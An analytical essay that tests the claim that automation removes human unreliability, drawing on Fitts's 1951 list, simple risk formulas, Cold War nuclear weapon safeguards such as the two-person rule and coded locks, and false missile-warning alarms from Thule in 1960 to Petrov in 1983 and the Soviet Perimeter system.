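# The claim that automation removes human unreliability, and its record in past safety debates

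## What the claim says and how to test it

Automation means giving a machine all or part of a job that a person used to do. People automate to work faster, to save money and to handle more work than their staff can. Where a mistake can kill someone or lose a fortune, they often also argue that people are unreliable, because people tire, misread dials, sell secrets and sometimes refuse orders. The reliability claim is that replacing a person with a machine removes these sources of unreliability. Engineers, officers, traders and officials have made this claim for about seventy years about nuclear weapons, airliners, share trading, battlefield weapons and cars. Companies now make it about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with their own tools and accounts.

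Supporters tend to put the claim in a sentence and leave the argument behind it unstated. *Reflections on Human Error*, a paper of 1989, names the assumption that helped to bring automatic devices into cockpits and elsewhere: once a machine does the work, human error is gone. In full, the argument runs:

1. People cause most of the failures in the system.
2. The machine lacks the traits that make people fail.
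3. Nothing else changes when the machine takes over.
4. So the failures disappear.

Step 1 depends on accident statistics, and people often misuse percentages for "human error". Even if step 1 is true, it is incomplete, because accident records list the failures that people caused but rarely the ones they prevented. Step 2 is easy to accept for many traits, such as sleepiness, which autopilots don't have.

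The argument therefore depends on step 3. The first two steps show only that one set of failures goes away, not how many new ones appear. New failures can come from the machine itself. Some of these are designer errors, which are mistakes in designing, programming or setting up a system. They take effect later, when the system runs. A designer error is also a human error, but the person who made it may have left the company years before anyone is hurt. New failures can also come from people who stay on in a different job, watching the machine or feeding it data. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of American air traffic control, describes a machine that works as its designers intended but acts on a wrong entry, with nobody checking what it does.

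The same study also finds that belief in automation as a cure for error is often correct, and that some types of human error do disappear. So step 3 is false as a general rule, but the conclusion may still be roughly true in a particular case.

### Three human failings

"Unreliable" covers largely unrelated failings. In error and fatigue, a person means to do the job but fails. An insider threat is deliberate harm by someone or something with trusted access. Defection is refusing orders, deserting or changing sides.

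A machine can fix one of these problems without fixing the others. A time lock on a bank vault stops a dishonest manager from emptying it on a Sunday but doesn't improve the manager's arithmetic, and a calculator helps with the arithmetic but doesn't prevent theft. A program that replaces the manager has no debts or grudges, but whoever can alter it now has the manager's access. If the program has replaced a hundred employees, that person has the access of all hundred.

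Defection differs from the other two because it is not always a failing. A soldier who refuses to fire on an attacking army endangers the people behind the line, but one who refuses to fire on a crowd of protesters protects the crowd. Using a machine that cannot refuse removes both kinds of refusal, and whether that is a gain depends on the orders the machine will receive.

Errors are also easier to measure than betrayals. They happen every day, so an inspector can count them, but betrayals are so rare that ten years without one is weak evidence that the guards, or the machine that replaced them, can be trusted.

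### Fitts's list and its critics

The best-known comparison of people with machines deals only with error and fatigue. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Fitts gathered nine colleagues to plan research for the American board that was developing new air traffic control equipment. Their report, Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, contains a list of what each side did better at the time:

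| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling it when it matters | Deduction and calculation |
| Induction, or reasoning from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
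| Judgement | |

The list contains only abilities, not loyalty or obedience, so it cannot support a claim about betrayal or refusal, even if its entries are still accurate.

The 1951 Fitts list has aged unevenly. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) found that people now credit machines with better detection, perception and long-term memory, three abilities in which the list rated humans higher. Fitts and his colleagues had expected some change of this kind and wrote that they could not foresee what engineers would build. Having fewer abilities in which humans are rated higher strengthens step 2 of the argument but not step 3.

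The 1951 report is far more doubtful about step 3 than its reputation suggests. It says that machines make fewer errors in specific tasks and never become "bored and inattentive", but it urges "great caution" in assuming that a person can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. According to the report, someone who has to act in an emergency must already understand the traffic as it stood just beforehand, and long inactive watching is one of the worst ways to keep a person alert. The report prefers to have machines check people and block dangerous mistakes, such as putting two aircraft in the same block of space. It notes that people still have to maintain and calibrate automatic equipment, and that slips in this work can have much the same consequences as slips at the controls. It also mentions, only as informed opinion, that automatic telephone exchanges had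 collapsed completely in disasters when human operators would have got at least some calls through.

Later critics mainly targeted step 3. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) takes its title from a nickname for such lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"). It argues that sorting tasks by who does them best cannot work, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The mistake in step 3 is usually called the substitution myth, which *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) describes as the belief that a new technology can take over human functions and improve the results without fundamentally altering the system around it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automation may enlarge the problems with the operator that it was supposed to remove.

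A study retold in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) illustrates the critics' point. Anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, they had to prepare the display before every operation by plugging in the cables, labelling each channel, setting the sensors to zero, assigning the channels to one window and calling that window up. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, though the equipment never showed it unless they set it up. The new equipment had created a task for the staff, and they could make a mistake at each step.

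Hollnagel and Dekker have weaker evidence for their claim that Fitts was the source of the view that automation is "the ultimate solution of replacing unreliable humans by reliable technology". They quote a sentence about engineers who perfected machines and neglected the worker, but Fitts did not write it. Morris Viteles quoted it in the report's foreword from an early nineteenth-century textbook. The passage goes on to rank the worker above every other instrument, as the only one that observes and corrects itself.

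Others defend the list outright. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that the report anticipated most of the problems later critics raised against it, including the loss of skill in pilots who rely on the autopilot. They also object that engineers cannot use theories of human-machine partnership to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong. Fitts himself, however, had by 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, still complain that colleagues reject the list reflexively.

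The critics are right that automation nearly always changes something else too, but this does not mean that the change outweighs the gain. De Winter and Dodou have a point here, because "automation transforms practice" is compatible with both a great improvement and a disaster, and we need numbers to tell which one occurred.

### A sum for error

Automated systems differ in how much they leave to the person. The National Research Council reprints a scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its own suggestion only if the person approves, an arrangement called a human in the loop. At the sixth, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At higher levels, the machine acts without asking, but designers often keep a person nearby for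 the handover, when the machine gives control back to the person, usually because it has met something it cannot handle.

For a system of that last kind, a simple formula replaces step 3:

*risk after automation = machine faults + (chance that a handover is needed × chance that the person then fails)*

In a hypothetical system, a person working alone fails once in 1,000 operations. A machine doing the same work fails through its own faults once in 10,000 operations and hands over to the person once in 1,000. Over 10,000 operations, the person alone would fail 10 times, while the machine would fail once and hand over 10 times. If the person fails at one handover in five, that adds 2 failures for a total of 3, and automation has removed most of the risk. If every handover fails, the total is 11, which is worse than having no machine.

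With these figures, the break-even point is nine failed handovers in ten, which is a generous margin. That margin shrinks quickly as handovers become more common. If one operation in 100 requires a handover and one handover in five still fails, the total risk is 21 in 10,000. This is about twice the risk of the person alone, although the machine's own faults are still ten times rarer than the person's.

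Someone who used to fail once in 1,000 operations might now fail once in five because the operations are different. The machine handles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to a person who may be out of practice and has not been following events. Fitts's report cites an early flight experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin correcting the aircraft, even though they were waiting to do so. The person would have failed in some of the hard cases anyway. If that is true of all of them, it explains the second result, because automation prevented none of the person's failures and the machine caused the eleventh.

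The formula counts all failures alike, which favours the machine. *Reflections on Human Error* raises the possibility that automation leaves fewer errors but more critical ones. Three failures that are each four times as harmful as the old kind do more harm than the original ten. The formula also has no separate term for cases where the machine fails to detect that it is in difficulty and carries on. Because there is no handover, these cases count as machine faults, and a test on ordinary cases can easily miss them.

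Testing the claim therefore requires at least four figures: how often people failed before automation, how often the machine fails by itself, how often it hands control to a person, and how often that person then copes. Anyone who compares only the first two is assuming step 3 without testing it.

### A sum for trust

The traditional protection against betrayal is a second person. If two guards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, again an invented figure, and they are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Suppose two copies of one program replace them, and the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes it open the door to the wrong person. If one copy has the fault, so does the other, so the chance that both fail is still 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than for the guards. Adding a third copy would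 not lower it.

In general, the probability that both guards fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. The second probability may be tiny if the guards are strangers, but it is 1 if they are copies with a shared fault.

Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share one fault. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database of such events at American power plants includes cases in which nothing has broken yet but two or more components have defects that would have made them fail when needed. Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues (2018) explain in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* that a single deficiency in how a plant is run can affect every backup component in a system, and that this possibility often adds substantially to the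 estimated risk. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that the mechanism "breaks the independence assumption", which is the assumption that allowed two failure chances of one in a thousand to be multiplied into one in a million.

Real guards are not perfectly independent either, since one can recruit the other. If a disloyal guard wins over the second one time in ten, the pair fails once in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the ideal figure but still ten times better than the copies. Copies are easier to fix, because once someone has found the fault, a repair can reach all of them, whereas nobody can correct the loyalty of a thousand guards overnight.

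Neither sum accounts for defection. Refusing an order is a failure if the order was right, but it prevents a mistake if the order was wrong. The value of refusals therefore depends on how many wrong orders the system will receive, which can't be determined by testing the machine.

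## Guarding nuclear weapons against their own crews, from the 1950s to the 1970s

American nuclear bombs of the late 1940s and early 1950s came in two pieces. The armed services stored the casing and explosives, while a civilian from the Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear core, a removable capsule, until the president ordered its release. Stevens (2001), who worked on warhead safety for three decades, describes how this arrangement ended in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Sandia engineers the warheads' non-nuclear parts. From 1957, new weapons had the core sealed inside the explosives and carried their own long-lasting batteries, so everything needed for a nuclear explosion was always in one place.

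More people could also reach the weapons. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) lists bombers on airborne alert, missiles ready for use within minutes, and weapons deployed with allied forces. A thief or a madman would previously have needed both pieces of a weapon, but now access to a single weapon might be enough.

Fred Iklé studied the risk of an unauthorized nuclear detonation at RAND, then the Air Force's think tank. In a later recollection, reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that an airman might sometimes have had access to one by himself and could have set it off alone. Deterrence could not prevent this, because a threat of retaliation works on governments but cannot "dissuade a madman". *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the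 weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing until they detect the conditions of real use.

An Air Force safety group reviewing a new missile warhead had already reached a similar view in January 1958. Its officers wrote that anyone who understood the circuits could detonate this warhead, or any other they had examined, with "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent". They concluded that the main protection was physical security, meaning fences and guards. Stevens recalls that his supervisor at Sandia, Bob Peurifoy, objected at once to relying on guards and had the arming lines fitted with switches that closed only under the forces of a missile's flight.

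These switches were meant to guard against honest mistakes. A laboratory director had, for example, seen a technician testing a warhead's connector with a meter. Sandia's engineers warned in 1961 that the existing precautions against accidents would not necessarily stop someone who wanted an explosion. They treated deliberate unauthorised acts as a separate hazard, which included sabotage, psychotic action and the seizure of weapons deployed with allies, as well as crews firing because they had bad local intelligence or misread a nearby nuclear accident. Tests of character would not have identified such crews, because they would have been sane and loyal.

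### A second person

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. It also requires more than one person to check that a firing order is genuine. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, describes how this worked for land-based missiles. After the authorisation code arrived, four officers in two separate underground capsules each had to decide to launch, and any other capsule in the squadron could send a command to stop the launch.

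Stevens traces the thinking behind the rule to Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, who sat on the early Air Force safety groups. Rawlings realised that hardware alone could not provide the extremely high level of safety required, and that the groups also had to count on the troops' disciplined behaviour. This is almost the reverse of the reliability claim, since the rule adds a person instead of removing one. It depends on the two people being independent, as in the earlier sum for trust.

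### Coded locks

A two-person rule does not protect a weapon if both people conspire or an allied army seizes it. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on the weapon. Its switch keeps a circuit needed for arming disconnected until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters holds the code and releases it with the order to fire, so a crew that has the weapon cannot use it before then. A page at Columbia University quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing the lock should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

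President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted protection against an ally seizing a weapon and against "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

Abrams found that as late as 1991 the American navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles, and that a captain and several officers acting together could physically launch them without permission. The safeguard on a submarine was that several people had to agree to a launch.

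A coded lock limits what a nuclear weapon's crew can do without the people who hold the code. It does not automate the crew's job, since people still have to judge whether an attack is under way and choose a target, and one person still has to send the code and another has to enter it. The lock therefore gives no protection against a wrong order from the top, such as one based on a false missile warning.

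### Screening the staff

The two-person rule and the locks both work better if few of the people involved are unstable. The Personnel Reliability Program was the American attempt to ensure this. Before starting nuclear duties, a candidate went through a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview. Commanders then watched for trouble and could remove people at any time. Abrams obtained the Defense Department's yearly figures, given here for every third year:

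| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

From 1975 to 1990, the yearly removals add up to 66,133. Drug abuse was the largest cause, with 19,863. Another 13,413 people had mental, physical or character traits that commanders thought would make them unreliable. A further 10,660 had been court-martialled or convicted of serious crimes, or had shown contempt for authority, and 10,132 had a poor attitude or lacked motivation. Alcohol abuse accounted for 6,919 and negligence for 5,146.

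Abrams thinks removals fell mainly because of drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy, both introduced in 1981. The timing fits only loosely, since the rate stayed near 5 per cent until 1983 and dropped in 1984. The program shrank partly because there were fewer weapons and storage sites, and partly because automated security and surveillance systems reduced the need for guards.

It is hard to judge the danger from these figures. The 1990 total counts people whom commanders found and removed over a year, many of whom had a bad attitude rather than a mental disorder, and it leaves out everyone the screening missed. The number of unstable people in the nuclear forces at any one time could therefore be lower or higher than the minimum of 1,900 that Abrams infers from that total.

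The screening program relied on colleagues to report warning signs, and they failed to do so for two certified men at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989 one of them, a young Marine, shot himself in a guard tower there after talking for weeks about killing himself. A year later, according to the official account, the other, a missile technician, killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then himself. A navy investigation found that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

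Neither case involved a nuclear weapon, and Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that no warhead has ever detonated by accident. That record cannot show how much the screening contributed, because the locks, the second person and luck also contributed.

### Soviet practice

The Soviet Union relied on separate storage for longer than the United States did. Through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, a separate custodial organisation kept the warheads at its own sites and released them to missile troops only on orders from above, so a crew that went mad or changed sides would have had no warhead to launch. This resembled the American capsule arrangement and became impractical for the same reason, once missiles stood in silos ready to fire.

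Storing warheads apart from missiles delays a launch. Abrams reports that China still kept its missiles without warheads around 1990 and that a crew would have needed two hours to prepare a launch. A country that expects to lose its missiles in the first half-hour of a war cannot accept that delay.

Soviet screening is harder to describe because the Soviet government published neither its rules nor its removal rates. Abrams found that recruiters looked for intelligent men with "sound" political backgrounds, and that Russians, barely half of the population, filled most of the sensitive nuclear posts. He thought the Soviets probably also had something like the American program. By then Soviet strategic weapons had electronic locks, though he was unsure whether the short-range ones did. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reports that Russia's nuclear weapon guards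 work under a three-man rule.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always fire on a valid order and never fire without one. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* calls this the "always-never" posture of nuclear states. But most measures that help prevent unauthorized firing can also interfere with carrying out a valid order.

The two-person rule makes a rogue launch far less likely, but it also makes a failed launch nearly twice as likely, because either officer can prevent the launch. If each officer has a 1 in 100 chance of freezing or refusing when a valid order comes, one officer working alone would fail to fire about once in 100 valid orders, and a pair who must act together would fail about twice. Missile squadrons could recover some of the lost reliability because other capsules could act if one crew did not.

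Engineers argued over the same trade-off in hardware. Sandia first proposed switches for the warhead of the Army's Jupiter missile that would close when the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army's project officer objected that they might interfere with the weapon at that critical moment. Peurifoy's team reversed the switches so that they responded to the launch instead, but Stevens writes that the Army never accepted the need for them.

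Safety measures did not always reduce readiness, however. Sandia's 1961 study argued that a safer weapon could make a higher state of alert tolerable, and Kennedy's decision supports this. He had halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also allowed more weapons to be sent abroad.

A weapon locked by a code is useless if the code does not arrive, so "always" now depended on radios and telephone lines surviving an attack. The Sandia engineers warned that a coded system might accidentally give an enemy or a subversive the means to disable a significant part of the American arsenal. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a fault or a traitor in the code system could affect thousands of weapons rather than the few within reach of a traitor in one crew. Commanders could avoid delay by handing out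 the codes early, as Abrams expected them to do for short-range weapons in a crisis, but this would remove the lock's protection when frightened people were most likely to misuse the weapons.

The best-known story about the codes concerns the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' locks to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. By his account, the generals worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks blocking an ordered one, and the crews' checklist included confirming that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

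The dispute remains open. Blair, a former officer, gave a detailed account from memory, which officials flatly denied. If he is right, the lock did nothing for years, and preventing an unauthorized launch depended on the officers who had to act together. The failure would have been easy to miss, because a lock with a code that everyone knows looks the same as a working one.

### Whether more guards mean more safety

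People remained the main defence in many places, and an obvious way to strengthen it was to add more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that this can backfire because each extra guard might be working for the other side. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives some evidence for this concern. It cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

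Adding people reduces the danger from a disloyal insider when the rules require them to act jointly, but increases it when each can act alone. If any one of ten guards can open a gate, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, there is almost a 1 in 100 chance that a disloyal guard could open it. If the gate opens only for two people together, a lone traitor can't open it.

Sagan's other concern is shirking, the tendency to take less care when others are also on watch. In an illustration that Bunn reproduces, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards together stop 84 per cent of attacks, five stop only 56 per cent, and six stop none.

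Bunn replies that the result depends on how the loss is modelled. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, five guards stop about 92 per cent of attacks and the total never collapses. He finds this more plausible because managers at many sites use large guard forces and evidently don't think the guards have become worthless. Extra people also allow a two-person rule that a small team couldn't staff, and a single turncoat matters less among twenty defenders than among five. He concedes that there are no public data on how strong the effects are and suggests measuring them in mock attacks.

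In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Hiring more guards first raised security, then lowered it as infiltrators got in and managers responded to each fall by hiring again. Shirking made the decline worse. But the simulation held the capacity to supervise guards constant while their number grew, and much of the decline follows from that assumption. The simulation supports the warning that guards become a danger when an organisation hires them faster than it can check them, which is narrower than Sagan's title suggests.

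## Missile warning and automatic retaliation, 1960 to 1991

Coded locks and staff screening could not stop a president from giving a valid order in response to a false report of attack, and from 1960 reports of attack came from computers. That autumn the United States switched on the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars designed to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine followed in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union built its own radars and satellites. Both countries then had to decide whether machines should only detect a possible attack or also determine whether it was real and retaliate.

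### The case for machines

The strongest argument for automating missile warning was the lack of time. A missile took about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that the Arctic radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, and that satellites were later expected to give perhaps 27. For missiles fired from submarines near the coast, the warning was three to seven minutes. Nobody could plot a hundred trajectories by hand in that time. Ray explains in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's own account of the radars, that a computer could estimate where each missile would land to within 300 miles from a few positions measured by radar.

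A false alarm showed Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, how little time there might be to respond to an attack. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how the Pentagon telephoned to tell him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the alarm had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

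A second argument for automation was that a first strike might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. An enemy that thought it could do this might attack in the hope of escaping punishment. A machine in a deep bunker could retaliate even if the leaders were dead, so an enemy that knew about it would gain nothing by killing them.

Planners also had to consider that crews might hesitate. An order to retaliate passes through many people and, as with the two-person rule, each extra person who must act makes it more likely that someone will freeze, disbelieve the order or refuse it. A radio signal that launches the missiles directly avoids this risk.

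These arguments support different systems. A shortage of time justifies automatic detection and calculation, which both countries built. The possible death of the leaders just means that someone or something else must be able to order a launch. Only the fear that people would hesitate justifies excluding them from the launch itself.

### Moonrise at Thule, 1960

The first radar station, at Thule in Greenland, sent out two flat beams, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. When an object crossed the lower beam and then the upper one, the computer could estimate its path from the two positions.

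On 5 October 1960, days after the station began work, the moon rose through the lower beam and set off an alarm at level five, the highest level. Radar measures distance by timing an echo. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses, so a computer can match the echo to the wrong pulse and place the object far too close. The alarm appeared at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that assessed warnings of attack. Ray writes that the officers treated it as false because the computer had not predicted any points of impact. The moon also took 20 minutes to reach the upper beam, far too slow for a missile.

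Some accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the computer's certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent, and notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others near panic. According to both Ray's history and the later study by Wainstein and colleagues, the missing impact points showed that the alarm was false. Neither mentions panic, though official historians might have left it out.

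The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric disturbances, but as Wright points out, nobody had thought about the moon. This was a designer error, and the Air Force probably made it worse by postponing Thule's tracking radar to save money. The original plans had included the radar partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force didn't finish it until July 1961.

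Engineers soon found a way to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer. Then vehicles driving near the antennas and the staff's own test equipment caused false alarms, and later satellites and their debris did too. The engineers fixed each problem only after it had caused an alarm.

### An exercise on the live screens, 1979

By 1979 NORAD's computers were sending warnings to screens at the Pentagon, at a reserve command post and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. When the data looked odd, duty officers at these posts held a telephone conference. If they could not dismiss the threat, they called in more senior officers for a threat assessment conference. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

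Two senators investigated the system after a run of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give these figures for the first stage:

| Conferences among duty officers | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |

Over 18 months, officers had to judge a possible attack about twice a week. They held four threat assessment conferences in that time, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

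One of the four took place on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. A test scenario had got into the live warning display, and the staff could not tell at first that it was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display had all the marks of a full-scale Soviet attack. A useful exercise has to resemble the attack it prepares people for, so the staff could not have exposed the error by looking harder at the screen.

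The officers checked the screen against other sources. The satellites and radars were working normally and also sent some of their data directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, where it showed no launches. Officers at both places noticed the mismatch within a minute, and the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters had taken off by then, and the president's emergency command aircraft also took off without him.

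According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display in a way that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Brown responded by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited spending for Congress, treated the alarm as a failure of procedure. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre. People caught this alarm, but they had also made it possible by running tests on the computers used for missile warning.

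### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. Seconds later it showed 200. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing. But their instructions were to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, and within two minutes they had told the crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for the first 12 minutes, then 200 submarine missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already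 landed. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off because its procedures required this during a threat assessment conference. Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the alarm was false: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the command posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. NORAD's own screen never showed the false data because it received its information by another route.

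In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, Brown explained that technicians had changed a program to recognise a repeat of the error, but that this first repair failed on 6 June. The senators add that NORAD was running the same equipment that day to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Later tests could not make the suspect chip fail, so the experts who blamed it were relying partly on inference.

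The chip failure was a machine fault, but it produced a false report of attack because the system's designers had made an error. Messages meant only to check the communication line included an unnecessary field for the number of attacking missiles, and nobody at NORAD could see what the equipment was sending. NORAD later changed the message format, installed a screen that showed outgoing messages, and added programs that compared each message with the data used to create it.

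Those programs do some of what the officers had done, since comparing two sources is simple enough for a computer. The officers caught the errors in 1979 and 1980 because engineers had given them a second source that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Without it, they would have had little basis for judging the warnings. A computer connected to the second source might have caught both errors too.

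Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Bomber crews had twice started their engines because of a faulty chip, but several senior people would still have had to act before any bomber attacked, so both descriptions can be right. GAO also found that year that false reports were continuing.

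### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The Soviet Union accepted its first warning satellites for service in December 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at their control centre south of Moscow when a computer there reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which was enough to change the warning to a missile attack.

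*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs what happened after the alarm. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also looked at the satellite image, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the next command post that he thought the alarm was false. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

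Petrov gave several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even at a tense time, and that the Americans would not start a war with only a few missiles. He also knew the system was new and gave false alarms. A program that compared two sources could have used the missing picture, but it could not have used what Petrov knew about American strategy unless someone had thought to include it.

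Podvig thinks many accounts exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, probably as far as the General Staff, where false alarms arrived fairly often. Podvig found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one, and thinks others would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, the next step would only have been a preliminary command, which connected the launch system but fired nothing. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

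Petrov's distrust of the computer was a safeguard, but it came from the computer's poor record. Podvig finds that Soviet operators generally shared this distrust. A system that had worked perfectly for ten years would have given fewer false alarms, but the officer on duty might have been more likely to believe the next one.

Soviet staff also caused false alarms themselves. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He did not tell his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's, and headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. NORAD had a similar accident in November 1979.

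### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions protects a country against false alarms, but its leaders may die in those explosions. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Podvig and Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system in advance. The General Staff sends a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
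2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Other equipment registers whether the bunker has lost contact with the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, a small team of duty officers in the bunker can send the launch order.
5. The order fires command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about half an hour they broadcast the order to the surviving missiles, which launch without any action by their own crews.

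Blair, the former launch officer who wrote about the Minuteman codes, reconstructed this from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system and with American officials. He describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a command rocket launched from a range in southern Russia relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched automatically towards Kamchatka in the far east.

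Former Soviet officers disagree about the fourth step. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, once a senior officer in the missile forces, told the American analyst John Hines in the early 1990s that the system could launch every remaining missile automatically, even if all the commanders were dead. General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on strategy at the General Staff, told Hines that his colleagues had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the command system, described a crew in a bunker who had to make the final decision. Blair's account falls between these, with a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else automatic.

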